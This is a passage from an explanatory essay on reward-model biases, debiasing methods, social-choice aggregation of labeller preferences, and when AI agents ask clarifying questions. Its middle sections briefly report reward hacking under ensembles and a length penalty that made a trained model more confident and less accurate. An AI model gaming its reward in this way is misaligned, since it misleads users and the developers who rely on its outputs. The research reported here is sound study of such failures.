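| Original reward model | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Retraining with RRM pairs | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Retraining with rewritten pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The large gain on Arena-StyleConflict is weak evidence that BiasReducer removed a preference for length. People preferred the shorter answer in every pair in that set, so a selector that always picked the shorter one would score 100%. For one reward model, BiasReducer set the strength of the length edit to 1.5 on this set, enough to reverse the preference. BiasReducer also had access to each benchmark's answers when selecting its edits, while the retrained models did not. On JudgeBiasBench, retraining with RRM pairs did better than BiasReducer for two of the five reward models.

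### What BiasReducer changed in best-of-N

The best-of-N experiment is more informative because the original and edited reward models chose from the same answers. Liu and colleagues tested one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, on answers from two small generators. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of each chosen answer from 1 to 10 and judged whether it was needlessly wordy. Each cell gives the results before and after the combined edits.

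| Generator | N | Quality | Needlessly wordy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 4.84 → 4.97 | 65% → 55% | 246 → 221 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 4.82 → 4.85 | 64% → 55% | 253 → 220 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 4.96 → 4.97 | 65% → 59% | 265 → 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 4.16 → 4.39 | 70% → 57% | 263 → 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 4.54 → 4.58 | 72% → 57% | 263 → 218 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 4.43 → 4.49 | 74% → 62% | 267 → 225 |

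The chosen answers were 10% to 17% shorter in all six comparisons, and quality didn't fall. With Qwen3-4B, the answers chosen by the original reward model grew by 19 words as the number of candidates rose from 16 to 256, while those chosen by the edited one grew by only 7. Applying just the top-ranked edit gave similar results, with slightly longer answers.

This is good evidence that the edits changed selection for length as intended. The gains in quality are small, and only one reward model was tested. The retrained models had no comparable best-of-N test, so the evidence for an advantage over retraining comes only from the benchmark scores. The evaluator also rated unsupported confidence, but the best-of-N results don't include those ratings.

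All seven attributes concern style. To change a preference between readings, a developer would have to supply examples of both readings and show that one direction captures the difference across tasks. A single edit is unlikely to work for every choice of reading, because choices such as keeping repeated scores and defining a scrolling flag have little in common.

### When removing one preference strengthens another

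Confidence deserves attention because of an experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a small Llama model with a strong reward model, but subtracted $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They averaged the results over four training runs for each setting.

| Measure | No penalty | Penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
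| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Its stated confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those and the length would have thought the penalty worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the untrained model, so the reward model alone did not cause these changes. The penalty probably had this effect because expressions of doubt make answers longer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already penalise such expressions. When a right answer included one, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average.

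A simpler version of this effect occurs in best-of-N selection even without training. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, length and confidence, which vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Among 64 candidates, the winner's confidence is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. Removing length from the score raises this to about 1.7, although the weight on confidence hasn't changed. The winner's quality rises by the same amount, because removing one influence strengthens all the others, wanted or unwanted.

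Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature or lowers quality. They construct four cases in which the reward model, the correction and all the test results are identical, and only the generator differs. After optimisation against the corrected reward, the outcomes include success, a shift to another feature and a loss of quality. To tell these apart, a developer must measure both quality and the other features in the system's outputs after optimisation. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed included all of this evidence.

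They then retested one of these corrections, which adjusts scores for length, on five reward models. When answers to all the AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. One model's accuracy in best-of-N selection on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points. A selector compares answers to the same prompt, so a correction that works only across prompts can make its choices worse.

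### Combining several selectors

A developer can also leave each selector as it is and average the scores of several. If each score has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of $k$ scores has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Five selectors with independent errors reduce the variance to 20% of a single selector's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more selectors can't bring it below 50%.

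*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reports that Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members often shared systematic errors. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model inherit similar values from it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out that when an AI labels the training data, the reward signal inherits that AI's blind spots. Two reward models trained on the same AI-generated labels could therefore share those blind spots even if their base models differ.

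Averaging the scores of several reward models might cancel some of their errors. Of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, some favoured padded answers and others penalised them, so averaging would offset part of the effect of length. But all five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt, and averaging would keep that preference. AI judges can share preferences too. In the study by Hosseini and colleagues, models from three developers nearly always applied the same unstated rule to incomplete rankings.

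A majority vote can strengthen a shared preference. If each of five judges independently picks the program that keeps repeats 60% of the time, the majority picks it 68% of the time. With 25 judges, this rises to about 85%. A developer could easily mistake the more consistent outcome for evidence that the judges have found the right reading.

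## Who should settle a choice that the evidence leaves open?

When the evidence allows two readings of what a user meant, any rule for choosing between them also determines who makes the choice.

Take the earlier pool of ten passing programs for the three-highest-scores task, seven of which keep repeats.

| Way of breaking the tie | What determines the reading | Program returned |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The generator's commonest reading | Keeps repeats |
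| Random draw | The generator's sampling rates | Keeps repeats 70% of the time |
| Learned score | The selector's training data and base model | Whichever kind scores higher |
| Written rule | The rule's author, and whoever interprets the rule | Whichever kind the rule favours |
| Question | The user's answer | Whichever kind the user wants |

Much of this influence is accidental. The developers of a generator probably never discussed repeated scores, and the labellers who trained a reward model may never have seen a list that contained any. People have to think about the choice only when someone asks about repeats or writes a rule that mentions them.

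### How pooled comparisons settle a disagreement

Reward models usually learn from the comparisons of many labellers, and the standard loss takes no account of who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that when labellers disagree, standard training ranks candidates by their Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. Let $p(a,b)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers $a$ to $b$. The Borda count of $a$ is its average over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all candidates:

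$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

The reason is visible in the loss. Training stops improving when each candidate's predicted win rate matches its real one, so that

$$\sum_{b} p(a,b) = \sum_{b} \sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)$$

The right-hand side grows with $r(a)$, so a candidate that wins more of its comparisons must get a higher score.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any candidate. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons per prompt and must generalise from one prompt to another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) therefore treats the Borda count as a limit that practical training only approximates.

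The Borda count, which gives an option one point each time a labeller ranks it above another option, can reject the option that most people want. Suppose labellers compare three programs on the list 90, 90, 80, 70. Program A keeps repeats and returns 90, 90, 80. Program B drops them and returns 90, 80, 70. Program C returns every entry that has one of the three highest values, which here is the whole list. Sixty percent of labellers want exactly three entries, with repeats, and rank A over B over C. The other 40% care about the three highest values and rank B over C over A. For every 100 labellers, B gets 140 points, A gets 120 and C gets 40, so B wins even though most labellers prefer A.

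| Program | Points from the 60% | Points from the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

B wins the Borda count, although 60% rank A first and A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known failures. B is still a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last, but it is of little use to a teacher who needed A.

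The result also depends on which programs the labellers compared. Without C, A would have beaten B. If A and B are equally common among the compared programs, B wins only when C makes up more than a fifth of them. The model that wrote the training examples therefore affects which side of the labellers' disagreement wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers may gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 0.8 and C's would rise to 1.0, and A would win with 1.2.

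Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to each person. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If leaving it out gave 1 point to each of the 80% who don't need it and took 10 points from each of the other 20%, including it would be better by 1.2 points on average but would still lose four comparisons in five. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons alone.

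Researchers have proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The text the model could see explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of judgment separately. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that labellers disagreed about an answer, but it doesn't show which labellers were right.

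A developer can also change the voting rule. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training losses that correspond to other classical voting rules. Choosing a loss is therefore partly a decision about how to treat disagreement, although developers may see it as a technical detail.

### Following the user's likely intent

One position is that the system should choose the reading this user most probably meant. If 60% of the people who make a request want repeats kept, always keeping them satisfies more people than any other choice made without further information. Context can improve the guess, for instance when the request mentions prizes. Guessing also takes none of the user's time.

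The weakness of this position is that the model's guess may not match the user's expectations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details, such as the place or period, from research questions given to agents that search the web and write long reports. They then graded each report on how well it answered the original question. Removing all the important details from the questions in one benchmark lowered the average score of an agent built on GPT-5.4 from 0.61 to 0.22.

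No agent could have recovered everything the researchers removed, so the fall mostly reflects that the agents answered a different question. The reports' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the evidence would not have revealed the problem. One original question asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, another agent, DR Tulu, wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood. The agents' search queries also used fewer words from the question and more that appeared in neither the question nor any retrieved document, which suggests that the agents filled the gaps from their training.

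### Following published rules

A published rule, such as "keep repeated values unless the user says otherwise", lets people know in advance what they will get. They can object to the rule, and everyone who makes the same request gets the same treatment. Like a rubric, it gives the discretion to whoever writes it, but only where its wording determines the result.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested how consistently AI models apply written rules. They took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models and restated each as a requirement on a response. Five open-weight models then judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one about equal treatment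 and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of them.

Requiring all five judges to agree is strict, since judges who each independently answered "yes" 90% of the time would fail to agree in 41% of cases. But 85% is still far too high to dismiss as occasional slips.

He and colleagues then borrowed methods that courts use to interpret laws. They wrote 12 instructions for the judges, including a narrow one that keeps close to the text and a broad one that looks to the rule's purpose. Without an instruction, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average, though the tendency varied by rule. On the five most disputed rules, tested on 5,000 conversations, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no instruction. The number of instructions that helped ranged from a few to many, depending on the rule.

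In a further experiment, a language model rewrote five rules to reduce disagreement. A single judge model applied all 12 instructions to each conversation, and He and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy:

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is the share of the 12 interpretations that lead to verdict $y$. For a yes-or-no verdict, $D$ is 0 when all 12 agree and 1 when they split evenly. The original rules averaged between 0.27 and 0.41, and the best rewrites between 0.02 and 0.10.

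Some of that agreement may have come from changing what the rule requires. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The rewrite requires that a response not "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe plainly satisfies the rewrite, but it is debatable whether it satisfies the original. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected rewrites saw no substantial change in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may still depart from what the rule's author intended.

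### Representing several groups

If rules affect many people, those people have a claim to help write them. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI, which He and colleagues describe. About 1,000 US adults submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers identified opinion groups among the participants and kept statements that reached a threshold of agreement within each group, so the largest group could not outvote the others.

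Statements that win agreement across groups can be less precise. He et al. note that legislators sometimes pass an ambiguous law because each side expects its own reading to prevail. Every group may accept a statement for the same reason, and the model that applies it then has to choose the reading. Participants also proposed conflicting statements, which the organisers had to filter.

Another approach gives each group a share of the outcomes. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes aligning models in proportion to the preferences of a population. Suppose 60% of users want repeats kept and 40% want them dropped, and the system cannot tell which group a user belongs to. Always keeping repeats satisfies 60% of users but none of the minority. Choosing at random in the same proportions satisfies only 52% overall ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), but each member of the minority has a 40% chance of getting the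 right program.

That trade makes more sense when an answer affects people besides the user or expresses a view on a contested question, because other people's preferences are then relevant. When a teacher wants a list of prizewinners, though, other users' preferences are only weak evidence of what the teacher meant, and the teacher is available to ask.

### How often do models ask?

Asking a question leaves the decision to the person who knows the answer. It can also bring out information they would not have thought to provide. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people often leave out what seems obvious to them.

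A system that notices an ambiguity may still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised many of the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80%. When they simply had to answer, no model sought clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

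The gap is partly an artefact of the recognition test, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that labelled every question ambiguous would have recognised 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also well out of date.

Newer models ask more often, but how often varies widely by model. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on office tasks with missing information and gave them a tool for questioning a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Wen and colleagues studied agents that had no special tool for questions. When all the important details were missing, the GPT-5.4 agent asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the benchmark. It stated an assumption in 8% to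 33%, and in the rest it gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

Stating an assumption lets the user spot a misreading but doesn't correct it. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues tested, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap, probably because agents notice the gaps that are hardest to fill.

Anthropic has published figures on why its coding agent, Claude Code, pauses. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, 35% of the pauses were to offer a choice between approaches, and 13% were to clarify a vague request. These percentages cover only the pauses, so they don't show how often the agent passed over an ambiguity without asking.

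### What a question costs

Answering clarifying questions takes time, but people may not mind. In the user study *Is That Clear?* (2026), people who answered them felt better understood and more satisfied than those who got a response straight away. They rated the responses as only slightly more useful (5.6 compared with 5.4), a difference that could be due to chance, and their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a question improved the result.

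A user's patience also affects which questions are worthwhile. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same underspecified tasks with different descriptions of the user. When the prompt described a user sitting beside the agent and waiting to answer, the agent passed 64.9% of the checkpoints. When it described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure, the agent passed 56%, but each question brought a larger gain.

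Clarification helps less the later it comes. Gulati and colleagues supplied missing information at fixed points in a task and recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, the rate was 78% when the clarification came after a tenth of the expected actions, 50% after three tenths and 39% after seven tenths, compared with 40% without any clarification. Missing input data could be supplied later, because agents found some of it themselves. The groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the early drop for goals is large. In the sessions where models chose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked halfway through.

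One person may also have to answer questions from several agents. In an example from *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), one coding agent needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and another needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either agent could first search old records for the answer. If there is an even chance that the records contain it, and each search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second has a 17% chance if the first fails, and the third has a 10% chance if both fail, so at some point it is better to ask than to search again.

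Wang and colleagues show that no way of ranking questions that considers each agent separately is always optimal, because each question delays the others. An agent with other work to do may benefit from asking early, since it can keep working while it waits and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. In simulations, their method for coordinating the agents reduced a combined measure of delays, searches and interruptions by 18% to 31% on average, compared with three common rules for when to ask.

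### When it is better not to ask

Asking is worthwhile only if the answer might change what the system does and the change matters enough. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule. Let $U(a)$ be the value of action $a$ to the user, $y$ the user's answer to question $q$, and $c$ the cost of asking. The net value of the question is

$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)] - c$$

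The first term is the expected value of acting after the answer, and the second is the value of acting now. The system asks the question with the highest net value, or acts immediately if no question's net value is positive.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the user wants repeats dropped, and that answering a question takes one minute. Whether the system should ask depends on what happens if it wrongly keeps the repeats.

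| Situation | Expected cost of not asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The error costs 20 minutes | 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes | Ask |
| The same error, but only one user in 50 has lists where repeats matter | 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12 minutes | Act |
| The user sees the error at once and corrects it in 2 minutes | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 minutes | Act |

The system is equally unsure of the reading in all three rows. If it asked the user whenever it was unsure enough, it would treat the rows alike and waste the user's time in two of them.

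The third situation is the least studied, because most research on clarification assumes that the conversation ends with the assistant's answer. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) allows for corrections. Their method, REVOIR, uses a language model to list possible intentions, simulate the user's replies and estimate the value of asking and of acting. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method in the comparison.

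On household tasks such as making breakfast, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's hidden preferences when its prompt included examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% while asking about five times as many questions. The users in these tests were also simulated, and may be more patient and consistent than real ones. With more reasoning effort, ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications, and their answers did not consistently improve.

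The case for acting without asking the user depends on how accurately the system estimates the consequences. A system with no information on whether the list is for prizes or a chart may underestimate how much repeats matter. The case is also weaker when nobody can undo the action, as with deleting log files to free disk space, or when the user would never notice the error.

### Showing more than one answer

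A system can also return several answers and label each with the interpretation it follows. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trains a model to do this. The user avoids a round of questions and can judge results directly, which is often easier than answering an abstract question about repeats. For programs, a selector that already looks for inputs on which candidates differ would need little change to show the user both outputs and let the user pick one.

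This works best when there are few readings. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) considers a request that depends on employees' performance and seniority. Seniority could mean age, rank or time since joining, and the request also leaves open how to measure performance and where to set the threshold. If each of these three points had three plausible options, the request would have 27 possible readings. A system would have to ask about the points that matter most and state its assumptions about the rest.

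Whoever writes the list of answers also influences the choice, because a user who sees two options may not realise that there was a third. When *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* compared ways of writing clarifying questions, the quality of the interpretations supplied to the model mattered more than which model wrote the final answer. For the scrolling text display, a list drawn from the candidates would have left out the flag's second meaning. Asking what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off would have let the user give either meaning.
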